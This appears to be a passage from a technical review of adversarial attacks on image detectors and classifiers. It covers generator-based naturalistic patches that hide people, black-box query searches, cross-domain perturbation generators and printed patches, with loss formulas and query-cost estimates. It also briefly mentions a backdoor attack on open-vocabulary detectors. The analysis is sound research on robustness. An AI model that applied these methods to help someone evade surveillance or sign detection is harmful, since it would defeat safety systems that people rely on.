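Even the lowest rate might be enough for an attacker who can put up several logos. If each had an independent 17% chance of working, ten logos would give an 84% chance that at least one did. But logos from the same generator may well fail together.

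### How well dog patches transfer

Hu and colleagues tested every dog patch on every detector. The table gives AP for people:

| Patch built on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 43.50 | 32.12 | 50.56 | 24.89 | 52.54 |
| YOLOv3 | 56.67 | 34.93 | 41.46 | 56.29 | 37.46 | 61.78 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 31.61 | 28.81 | 10.02 | 65.13 | 18.61 | 55.08 |
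| YOLOv4 | 44.27 | 56.59 | 56.61 | 22.63 | 50.04 | 59.42 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 37.79 | 21.69 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.26 | 39.05 | 37.06 | 51.46 | 29.06 | 42.47 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together | 49.42 | 35.46 | 25.29 | 51.71 | 18.51 | 61.28 |
| None (plain grey patch) | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| YOLOv2, unconstrained patch (Thys and colleagues) | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

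With the YOLOv4-tiny patch, AP is between 21.69 and 46.80 on the other YOLO versions. On Faster R-CNN it is 59.97, barely lower than with a plain grey patch. No dog patch built on a YOLO detector brings Faster R-CNN's AP more than 9 points below its AP with the grey patch.

Transfer in the opposite direction works much better. The patch built on Faster R-CNN reduces AP to 28.26 on YOLOv2 and 29.06 on YOLOv4-tiny, both lower than the 42.47 on Faster R-CNN itself.

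Grey may be an unusually strong control. Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 detectors they tested were sensitive to mid-grey patches, and they suspect this is because training often pads images with the same grey. Faster R-CNN was not among the 28, but grey also lowers its AP more than random noise does.

Building one patch on three detectors at once didn't improve transfer. On the three detectors left out of that search, the joint patch did slightly worse than the YOLOv4-tiny patch. Each row of the table covers only one patch, though, and the starting vector alone can change AP by several points.

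The unconstrained patch was built using only YOLOv2, but it works better than every dog patch on every detector, including the dog patches built using the detector being tested.

### A search that uses only the detector's outputs

Lapid and colleagues took the second route with an attack called BBNP, for Black-Box Naturalistic Patch. It uses the same frozen BigGAN as the dog attack, but replaces the gradient with an estimate from trial and error. At each step, the attacker makes n slightly different copies of z, generates a patch from each, pastes it onto photographs of people, and records the loss Lᵢ. If εᵢ is the random noise added to copy i and σ scales the noise, the estimated gradient is

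g = (1/nσ) Σᵢ Lᵢ εᵢ

and the attacker moves z a small distance in the direction of −g. This method is called an evolution strategy.

Suppose z has only two numbers, (1, 2), σ is 0.1, and the attacker tries four copies:

| Noise εᵢ | Copy of z | Loss Lᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 2) | 0.78 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2) | 0.82 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2.1) | 0.81 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 1.9) | 0.79 |

The sum of Lᵢεᵢ is (0.78 − 0.82, 0.81 − 0.79) = (−0.04, 0.02). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives g = (−0.1, 0.05). With a step size of 1, z becomes (1.1, 1.95). The first number rises and the second falls, and both changes should lower the loss. The real search draws random noise in 120 dimensions, which makes each estimate much rougher, and repeats the step 1,000 times.

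The loss sums objectness times person probability over all detected people, instead of taking only the strongest box. Lapid and colleagues found that this product worked better than objectness alone, the opposite of what Thys and colleagues found on YOLOv2.

The loss also includes the dog attack's smoothness term and a classification loss that keeps the patch recognisable. The classification loss comes from a separate ImageNet classifier, which the attacker can run without access to the target. Lapid and colleagues added this loss because the patches often became highly abstract without it. They also clip the entries of z at ±10, compared with ±50 in the dog attack.

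### How well the query search hides people

Lapid and colleagues tested five detectors, including DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. They ran BBNP with eight combinations of settings per detector. The table gives the best and worst AP for people, along with the best result for each alternative:

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
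|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| BBNP, best of eight | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| BBNP, worst of eight | 33.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 77.7 |
| Sparse-RS (pixels) | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Square Attack (pixels) | 43.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| Evolution strategy (pixels) | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search (pixels) | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
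| Random search (latent vector) | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| White-box dog attack (Hu and colleagues) | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| White-box unconstrained attack (Thys and colleagues) | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

BBNP clearly beats the other black-box attacks. Even its worst run has a lower AP than the best alternative on every detector.

Lapid and colleagues also write that BBNP did better than both white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD, but their table only partly supports this. On YOLOv5s, BBNP beat the dog attack but not the unconstrained attack, which reached 25.6. On SSD, it beat the unconstrained attack but not the dog attack, which reached 35.9. It beat both only on DETR.

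Lapid and colleagues left both white-box attacks at their default settings, which may suit DETR badly, so the DETR result doesn't show that gradients are useless against transformers. An attacker with the weights could also run BBNP, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as BBNP.

Forty people also rated how natural three patches from each method looked. On a scale from 0 to 100, BBNP's patches averaged 72.3, the dog attack's 59.6 and the unconstrained attack's 14.6. The dog attack's three scores ranged from 25 to 100, so the ranking of the two generator methods could easily change with other patches.

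### Why 120 numbers are easier to search than an image

BBNP and the evolution strategy on pixels estimate gradients in much the same way, yet they differ by 30 to 62 points of AP. The number of values being searched can explain most of this. Suppose the loss changes linearly and the attacker measures each loss relative to the average. With n trials and d values, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is then roughly

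√(n / (n + d))

A cosine of 1 means the estimate matches the true direction exactly, and 0 means it is unrelated. With 110 trials, the cosine is about 0.69 for the 120 numbers in z but about 0.05 for the 49,152 values of a 128 × 128 colour image, so each step on the pixels is nearly random. Lapid and colleagues compare z with the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 image, for which the estimate would be even worse. This fits the table, where the evolution strategy on pixels does little better than random search.

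Moving to the latent space helps random search much less, lowering AP by only 2 to 20 points. Part of that gain may come from smooth pictures hiding people better than noise does, rather than from the search. In tests by Hu and colleagues on YOLOv3-tiny, plain grey left AP at 67.52 and random noise left it at 78.91, close to the 68.2 and 79.6 that the two random searches reached on the same type of detector. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different patch sizes.

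Pixel searches can also do better if they change whole blocks at once, as Square Attack and Sparse-RS do. Both come much closer to BBNP on the two small YOLO detectors. BBNP's advantage therefore depends on the search method as well as on the generator.

### What the search costs

Lapid and colleagues allowed each black-box attack 110,000 queries, or 110 copies of z for each of 1,000 steps. This appears to count each patch once, although the method averages the loss over several photographs. With eight photographs per patch, the batch size in the white-box dog attack, the attacker would submit 880,000 images, which would take about ten days at one image per second.

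The attacker also needs the detector's confidence scores. In the toy example, the four losses differ by only a few hundredths, and a system that reports just "person" or "no person" would give the same output for all four. Lapid and colleagues note that many commercial image-recognition services return scores, but acknowledge that scores won't always be available. A surveillance camera that only raises an alarm would be much harder to attack.

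Later work limits the number of queries to the detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes PatchBandit, which chooses the patch's position, texture and size together under a fixed query budget, and enlarges the patch depending on how the search is progressing. It updates the texture with an evolution strategy instead of searching a generator's latent space, so its patches don't have to look like any particular kind of image.

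An attacker can also combine the two routes by running BBNP on one detector and using the patch on another. Lapid and colleagues tested 20 pairs of detectors, and BBNP transferred better than all the other black-box attacks in 15 of them. Sparse-RS did better in four of the remaining five, all with Tiny-YOLOv4 as the target. Patches built on the other four detectors left DETR's AP at 77 to 80, compared with 57.3 when BBNP ran on DETR directly.

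### Old patches on newer detectors

Most of these detectors date from 2020 or earlier. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison a patch called NatPatch, which appears to be the YOLOv2 patch from Hu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues put it on the clothes of computer-generated pedestrians, seen from above against roadside photographs. The patch succeeded 69.14% of the time on YOLOv2 and 27.43% on Faster R-CNN, compared with at most 17% and 7% for plain or random patches.

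The patch did almost nothing against newer detectors. Small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found 98.29%, 96.97% and 98.29% of the pedestrians. The camera angle can't be the main reason, because the patch worked on YOLOv2 in the same kind of scene. The patch's natural look isn't the main reason either, because the unconstrained patch from Thys and colleagues also failed, with the three detectors finding 92% to 97% of pedestrians.

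These figures show that an old patch transfers badly, but newer detectors may not resist a new search. Bayer and colleagues optimised 280 unconstrained patches on 28 detectors, ranging from YOLOv7 to YOLOv10 and including the transformer RT-DETR, and many still transferred. They could do this because the weights of all 28 detectors are public. An attacker can therefore search for a patch directly on an unmodified public detector, without relying on transfer.

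They also found that patches built on larger detectors usually transferred better. The dog patches don't follow this pattern. In the table from Hu and colleagues, the YOLOv4-tiny patch transfers better than the full YOLOv4 patch to every detector where the two can be compared, except Faster R-CNN, where they are about equal. The generator may be too restricted to produce a strong patch against a large detector, since the YOLOv4 patch only reduces AP to 22.63 on YOLOv4 itself.

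Other recent patches have more success than NatPatch, although newer detectors still tend to be harder to attack. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) measured how well camouflage patterns optimised without an image generator transferred between YOLO versions. The average relative drop in AP was about 0.37, but only 0.18 for YOLOv9e and 0.27 for YOLOv12n. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its TriPatch method transfers strongly among YOLO versions and in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

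An attack that seems to be the method of Hu and colleagues did much better in one test on a newer detector. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) applied this attack, which it abbreviates as NAP, to everyday objects. In a physical setting, a patch built on Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's confidence in a potted plant by 41.6% and YOLOv11's by 100%. Part of the drop may come from the patch covering the plant, since Wu and colleagues found that plain grey patches badly disrupt the detection of most objects other than people.

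Results for transformer detectors conflict. Lapid and colleagues found that patches built on DETR worked better on other detectors than other detectors' patches worked on DETR. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with unconstrained patches. Those built on the transformer D-DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors, while those built on YOLO detectors succeeded 16% to 62% of the time on D-DETR. But in the larger study by Bayer and colleagues, patches built on RT-DETR were among the worst at transferring. Knowing that a detector is a transformer is evidently not enough to predict how well its patches will transfer.

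Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever objects a user names in text. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes an attack that made two of them, Grounding DINO and GLIP, miss or mislabel objects when a trigger image was present. The attacker tampers with the detector while adapting it to a new task, so the attack's success doesn't show that a search could find a harmful logo or dog image for an untouched detector. Letting users choose the classes also complicates the logo attack, because a detector asked to find logos is right to report one.

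## Can a generator trained on one kind of image make noise that works on another?

A perturbation generator is a network trained to turn any photograph into a slightly altered copy that misleads a model the attacker knows. The attacker does most of the work once, during training, and can then use the generator to alter new photographs and try them against unfamiliar models. By contrast, an attacker who builds a patch on one detector, or queries another thousands of times, has to start again for each new patch.

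Most research on such generators concerns classifiers. It shows that noise can work across very different image collections, but the highest success rates come from tests in which the attacker's model and the target were both trained on ImageNet.

### How a perturbation generator works

Unlike in the logo and dog attacks, the attacker trains the generator's own weights and needs no search afterwards. The known model, called the surrogate, keeps its weights fixed. Each round of training has four steps:

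1. The generator G takes a photograph x and outputs an altered version.
2. The attacker clips the output so that no pixel differs from x by more than ε.
3. The surrogate processes the clipped image x′.
4. The attacker computes a loss from the surrogate's response and adjusts G's weights.

The clipping in step 2 is

x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. If a pixel is 120 and ε is 10, a generator output of 200 becomes 130, and an output of 123 stays the same.

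Such an attack involves three sets of training images: the generator's, the surrogate's and the target's. Researchers often call an attack "cross-domain" when only the generator's set differs from the target's. The attacker may then have no direct knowledge of the target's training images, but the surrogate has learned from them.

### The relativistic loss

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays and used them to alter ordinary photographs. They also changed the training loss.

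The usual choice is cross-entropy. Let a(k) be the surrogate's raw score for class k on the clean image, a′(k) its score on the altered image, and y the label it gives the clean image. The attacker trains the generator to raise

CE = −log [ exp(a′(y)) / Σₖ exp(a′(k)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the surrogate still assigns to y. The training images don't need labels, because y can be the surrogate's own prediction. An ImageNet classifier assigns some label to every painting, and the generator only has to change that label.

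The relativistic version subtracts the clean scores first:

RCE = −log [ exp(a′(y) − a(y)) / Σₖ exp(a′(k) − a(k)) ]

Suppose there are three classes and the clean scores are 10, 4 and 2. At the start of training, the noise has no effect, so the altered image gets the same scores. The surrogate gives the first class a probability of 99.7%, and the gradient of CE with respect to that class's score is only 0.003 in size, so the generator has little to learn from. The differences in RCE are all zero, so the fraction is 1/3 and the gradient is 0.67. If the altered scores later reach 7, 6 and 2, the gradients are 0.27 for CE and 0.99 for RCE.

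Naseer and colleagues argue that comparing clean and altered images teaches the generator a contrast that doesn't depend on the kind of image. The larger gradient is a simpler explanation, and it would help with any training images.

They measured the gain with a generator trained on paintings, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes:

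| Target classifier | Cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% |
| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.32% | 77.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% |

The relativistic loss adds 7 to 9 points, but most of the effect occurs without it. The surrogate and all four target models were trained on ImageNet.

### Do the generator's training images matter?

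The best-known result of this study is a fooling rate of about 99% with ε = 10, from generators that had never processed an ImageNet photograph. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators on ImageNet itself, which shows how much the choice of images matters:

| Surrogate | Generator trained on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.58% | 98.97% | 47.90% |
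| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.83% | 99.56% | 58.18% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75% | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | 98.03% |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.94% | 88.84% | 94.18% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40% | 93.26% | 99.02% |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, training the generator on comics works at least as well as training it on ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the photographs do better by 4 to 9 points on the two VGG classifiers and 1 to 5 points on ResNet-152 itself. The target's architecture can matter far more than the training images. Noise built on VGG-16 fools the closely related VGG-19 almost every time but ResNet-152 only about half the time.

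The generator's training images mattered more against classifiers that had been trained on deliberately perturbed images (adversarial training). With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16, all three generators fooled ordinary classifiers at least 97% of the time. Against three adversarially trained classifiers, the generator trained on paintings succeeded 65% to 75% of the time, the one trained on ImageNet 36% to 61%, and the one trained on comics 23% to 47%.

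This result may reflect the length of training or the size of each collection rather than a special property of paintings. Naseer and colleagues found that longer training made noise more effective against an ordinary classifier but less effective against its adversarially trained version, so they stopped training early when attacking adversarially trained models. The three collections contain about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic images and 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

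### A surrogate trained on chest X-rays

Naseer and colleagues also ran a much stricter test, with CheXNet as the surrogate. CheXNet is a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, so it has neither ImageNet's labels nor its kind of image. They included random (Gaussian) noise as a control, because strong enough noise of any kind changes some labels. The table gives fooling rates on three ImageNet classifiers:

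| Noise | VGG-19, ε = 10 | ResNet-50, ε = 10 | DenseNet-121, ε = 10 | VGG-19, ε = 32 | ResNet-50, ε = 32 | DenseNet-121, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% | 61.07% | 47.21% | 39.90% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% | 87.08% | 69.05% | 63.78% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% | 87.90% | 71.91% | 71.85% |
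| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% | 88.12% | 62.17% | 59.49% |

At ε = 10, the limit used for the 99% result, noise from the comics generator changes about twice as many labels as random noise. The X-ray generator is the only one whose training images and surrogate task are both unrelated to ordinary pictures. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, its noise does only about 4 points better than random noise.

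The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% for the X-ray generator and about 72% for the comics generator. These match the results at ε = 32, where each pixel can change by up to an eighth of its full range. At that setting, random noise alone changes 40% to 61% of labels.

The fooling rate also counts images that the classifier had already mislabelled. The attack looks weaker when measured by accuracy. At ε = 10, ResNet-50 labels 70.74% of images correctly with random noise, 67.72% with the X-ray generator's noise and 59.26% with the comics generator's.

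For every kind of noise, the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three targets to fool, even though CheXNet is also a DenseNet-121. Sharing an architecture evidently didn't make up for different training data. The two models may not be fully independent, though, because CheXNet's developers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Unless Naseer and colleagues used a version trained from scratch, CheXNet may have kept some of what it learned from ImageNet.

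### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) reversed the direction by training the generator on ImageNet and attacking models trained on other images. Their attacker has ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, which anyone can download, but can't query the target and knows nothing about its training data or categories. These conditions match an attack on a private model better than tests against an ImageNet classifier do.

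Naseer and colleagues' loss uses the surrogate's final scores, which are specific to its own categories. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead target a middle layer, on the assumption that different networks learn similar general features there. If f(x) is the list of values in that layer, they train the generator to reduce the cosine similarity

L = f(x′)·f(x) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

For example, changing the features from (3, 4) to (4, 3) lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.96, while changing them to (4, −3) lowers it to 0. This loss doesn't use class labels.

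They also tried two additions. *Random normalisation* varies the brightness and contrast of the images during training, because these differ between datasets. For instance, ImageNet's pixel values vary about twice as much as those in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *Domain-agnostic attention* averages the layer's feature maps to find where the main object is, then gives that area more weight in the loss.

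The table shows the accuracy of four target classifiers under attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained every generator on ImageNet, including the one with Naseer and colleagues' loss:

| Target's dataset | No attack | Naseer and colleagues' loss | Middle-layer loss | Middle-layer loss with random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 66.41% | 57.38% | 52.81% |
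| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 32.37% | 22.47% | 20.82% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 72.91% | 69.45% | 67.55% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 92.17% | 90.44% | 88.03% |

The middle-layer loss does better on all four, but its effect ranges from severe to slight. Resemblance to ImageNet doesn't explain all of this variation. It could explain the small effect on SVHN, since house numbers look very different from most ImageNet photographs, but it doesn't explain the result on STL-10. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, and nine of its ten categories are also in CIFAR-10, yet its classifier lost only 8 points while the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 36. CIFAR-10's images are much smaller, at 32 × 32 pixels compared with 96 × 96, and the classifiers differ too. Either difference could matter more than how closely the target's images resemble the generator's training images.

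This comparison also has no random-noise control, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the CIFAR classifiers would lose to any noise of this strength. But it does include other attacks. One of them, PGD, optimises noise for each image separately and left the CIFAR-10 classifier at 79.63% accuracy, so the effect of the generator's noise isn't due to its strength alone.

The attack worked better on classifiers that distinguish species of bird, models of car or types of aircraft. These averaged about 91% accuracy without an attack. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the middle-layer loss reduced the average to 29.23%, while Naseer and colleagues' loss reduced it to 61.91%. Across four surrogates, accuracy was 46.52% with the middle-layer loss. Random normalisation lowered it to 39.33%, and domain-agnostic attention to 36.42%.

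One reason may be that these tasks depend on small differences between classes. A classifier with 200 bird species makes an error if it confuses two similar sparrows, which takes a smaller change to the image than making a classifier mistake a ship for a frog. Another possible reason is that developers often start such classifiers from networks pretrained on ImageNet. If these targets began that way, they had more in common with the surrogate than the setting suggests.

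### Choosing the wrong label

All of these attacks are untargeted. Earlier targeted methods often needed a separate generator for each target class.

*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a single generator trained for many labels. The generator takes a photograph and a description such as "a photo of a sea lion". CLIP converts the description into a list of numbers, which the generator combines with features of the photograph to produce noise. The generator is trained to make the surrogate output the described class.

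With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and eight possible target classes, the method succeeded 85.66% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 34.24% on Inception-ResNet-v2. An earlier generator that receives the class as a simple code instead of text succeeded 64.20% and 20.28% of the time on the same models.

The text may explain little of this improvement. When Fang and colleagues removed the layers that feed CLIP's numbers into the later part of the generator, replacing class codes with text raised success by only 0.1 to 3.2 points. Adding those layers back produced most of the gain.

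They trained the generator on COCO photographs or on comics, then attacked an ImageNet classifier. The success rate fell, especially with comics, but stayed well above the earlier generator's. Their surrogate models had been trained on ImageNet, like the target, even though they describe the attacker as knowing nothing about the target's training data.

### The leakage criticism

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, call this data leakage. They argue that earlier targeted attacks aren't truly cross-domain, because the attacker trains the generator against a classifier that has already learned from the supposedly unknown dataset. They include the methods of Naseer and colleagues and Fang and colleagues in this criticism. The table shows where ImageNet appears in each test:

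| Test | Generator trained on | Surrogate trained on | Target trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues, 99% result | Paintings or comics | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Naseer and colleagues, CheXNet | Paintings, comics or X-rays | Chest X-rays | ImageNet |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | Seven other datasets |
| Fang and colleagues, cross-domain | COCO or comics | ImageNet | ImageNet |
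| Gonçalves and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | Seven other datasets |

The criticism clearly applies to Fang and colleagues' cross-domain test. It applies less well to Naseer and colleagues' paper as a whole, because they made the distinction themselves. They use the term "cross-domain black-box" only for attackers without a model trained on the target's data, and the CheXNet test meets that condition. But the attack in that test is untargeted, and its results are much weaker than the 99% in the abstract.

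Gonçalves and colleagues also write that Fang and colleagues' method uses all the images of the unknown dataset to learn what each target class looks like. Fang and colleagues' own description contradicts this, at least for their cross-domain test. They say an advantage of their method is that it needs no images of the target class, because the class is specified by text. The leak through the surrogate exists whichever description is correct.

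Whether the leak matters depends on which surrogate the attacker can get. ImageNet classifiers are free to download, so an attacker targeting a model trained on public data could well have a suitable one. No such surrogate would exist for a model trained on a hospital's or carmaker's private data, and the 99% result would be a poor guide to how well the attack would work there.

Gonçalves and colleagues then built a targeted attack without the leak. Their generator takes two images, one to alter and one showing the target class, and the main loss is

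L = 1 − f(x′)·f(t) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(t)‖)

where t is the example of the target class and f again gives the features in a middle layer. The attack of Zhang, Li and colleagues moves the altered image's features away from those of the original, while this one moves them towards those of another image. The attacker can supply a picture of a bird species that neither the generator nor the surrogate has a label for.

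They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how often a target classifier output the requested class. An attack that sent images to arbitrary classes would match the request about once in K attempts, where K is the number of classes. The table gives results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. For aircraft, cars and birds, the target is also a ResNet-50.

| Target's dataset | Classes | Chance | Fang and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
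|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.86% | 11.76% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 10.24% | 6.69% |
| SVHN | 10 | 10% | 9.87% | 19.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 1.00% | 4.02% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1% | 1.74% | 13.37% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.56% | 8.87% |
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 0.54% | 9.07% |

Fang and colleagues' method stays close to chance throughout. The new method does far better than chance on aircraft, cars and birds, but it is below chance on STL-10 and barely above it on CIFAR-10. It usually fails even where it beats chance, and its best result on any of these datasets, including results with other surrogates and targets, is about 21%.

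The comparison puts Fang and colleagues' method at a disadvantage because they designed it for classes included in its training. Gonçalves and colleagues requested only classes outside the 200 used for training. Of the images it misclassified, the target assigned about 30% to one of the 200 training classes with Fang and colleagues' method, compared with about 20% with random noise. The generator's noise was partly pushing images toward its training classes instead of the requested ones.

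Gonçalves and colleagues also tested their method on the 800 ImageNet classes left out of the generator's training. With three different surrogates, success rates on other ImageNet classifiers ranged from 4% to 57%, compared with about 0.1% by chance. However, the surrogates had learned all 1,000 classes, which is the kind of leak they criticise. Success rates were lower on other datasets, which suggests how much it helps to train the surrogate on the target's data, although the images and classifiers also differ.

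### What reaches object detectors

None of these four studies attacked a detector, and Gonçalves and colleagues leave detection to future work. The studies' success rates measure how often labels changed, so they don't show how often a detector would miss an object.

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained a perturbation generator directly against a detector. They used 5,011 photographs from the PASCAL VOC benchmark, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. One part of their loss pushes each confidently proposed region towards a wrong class. This depends on region proposals, which single-pass detectors such as SSD300 don't use, so they added a second part that acts on the network's middle layers:

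L_fea = Σₘ ‖Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖

Xₘ holds the features in layer m, Rₘ is a fixed set of random features, and Aₘ weights each location by how strongly the region proposals indicate an object there. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As L_fea falls, the features of objects become more like random values. The background affects the loss less because Aₘ gives it less weight.

Wei and colleagues compared their generator, UEA, with DAG, an earlier attack that optimises noise separately for each image. They measured mAP on 4,952 test photographs:

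| Images | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |

Both attacks almost disable Faster R-CNN, but only UEA transfers to SSD300. When Wei and colleagues trained the generator without the feature loss, which acts on the detector's middle layers, it had a limited effect on SSD300, so this loss seems to make the attack transfer.

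The speed makes it practical to alter every frame of a video. On a video dataset, UEA reduced mAP from 0.43 to 0.03 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.06 for SSD300.

UEA's result shows transfer between detectors, not between image domains. The generator and both detectors were trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. Both detectors use the same feature network, VGG16, which Wei and colleagues deliberately exploit. They expect the attack to work on most detectors because most contain a feature network, but they didn't test a detector with a different one. UEA penalises large changes instead of setting a limit ε, so its noise isn't directly comparable with noise limited to ε = 10.

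Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) came closer to a cross-domain attack on detectors in *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. They trained generators against ImageNet classifiers, without using a detector. Each generator turns random numbers into a single noise pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph. The loss pushes the classifier towards the label it scores as least likely. They then resized or combined the patterns to fit larger photographs and applied them to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

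Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the noise works on both detectors, even though the task, model and dataset all changed. But their test is narrower than the paper's title implies, because they used photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC and COCO rather than a driving dataset. The target detectors were also general-purpose models, so the results don't show that the noise would hide a traffic sign from a detector trained on road images.

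The change of domain is also smaller than the change from X-rays to ImageNet. ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO all contain ordinary photographs of many of the same kinds of object. Developers commonly pretrain a detector's feature network on ImageNet, so a detector may share learned features with an ImageNet classifier. Testing the same noise on detectors trained from scratch on road images, with random noise as a control, would show how much of the transfer depends on that pretraining.

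## Do the generated objects still work when printed and filmed?

In small trials, both original attacks still worked after printing. Printed logos fooled sign detectors in most photographs, and a T-shirt printed with a generated dog hid its wearer from the detector in more than half of the video frames. Neither trial measured how much printing weakened the attack, but later studies have measured this for patches made without a generator.

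### What changes between a file and a print

In a digital test, the detector receives the exact pixels that the search produced. A printed picture reaches the detector only after it has been placed in a real scene and filmed. Nguyen and colleagues list several things that can go wrong: printing loses fine detail, light changes unpredictably, cameras differ in resolution and colour depth, and a moving body bends the fabric. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also cites earlier work which found that differences in cameras' internal image processing can strongly affect a patch.

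The pattern covers fewer pixels when the patch is farther from the camera or turned away from it. A patch that appears 100 pixels wide at 2 m appears only 20 pixels wide at 10 m, and turning it 60° away from the camera halves that to 10.

Printers also can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Many attackers therefore add a term to the loss function that penalises unprintable colours. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports that this greatly reduced the colour loss, but the printed patch was still less smooth than the digital one.

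*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compared patches pasted into an image with the same patches applied as stickers. More than 99% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference was over 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, though slight misalignment could explain some of this. The printed patches, which came from two attack methods, had little effect. They lowered YOLOv3's average confidence in the target objects from 0.96 to 0.88 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.98 to 0.93.

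Generated logos, with their large areas of flat colour, may survive printing better than most patches, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Nine printed logos

Kotuliak and colleagues made one logo for each combination of three detectors and three sign categories. They printed the nine logos 20 cm wide on ordinary paper and photographed each from six positions. They ran all three detectors on every photograph.

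Each cell below covers 18 photographs (three logos from six positions) and counts those in which the detector reported the intended sign at any confidence:

| Built on | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | SSD MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| SSD MobileNet | 7 | 14 | 8 |

The logos fooled the detector used to build them in 42 of 54 cases (78%) and the other detectors in 62 of 108 (57%). If we count only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, the totals fall to 39 and 52.

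The 57% is well above the average of about 37% in the digital transfer test, even though printing shouldn't make a logo transfer better. The small sample is a likely reason. Each logo accounts for 12 of the 108 cases, so one or two unusually good logos could raise the total considerably.

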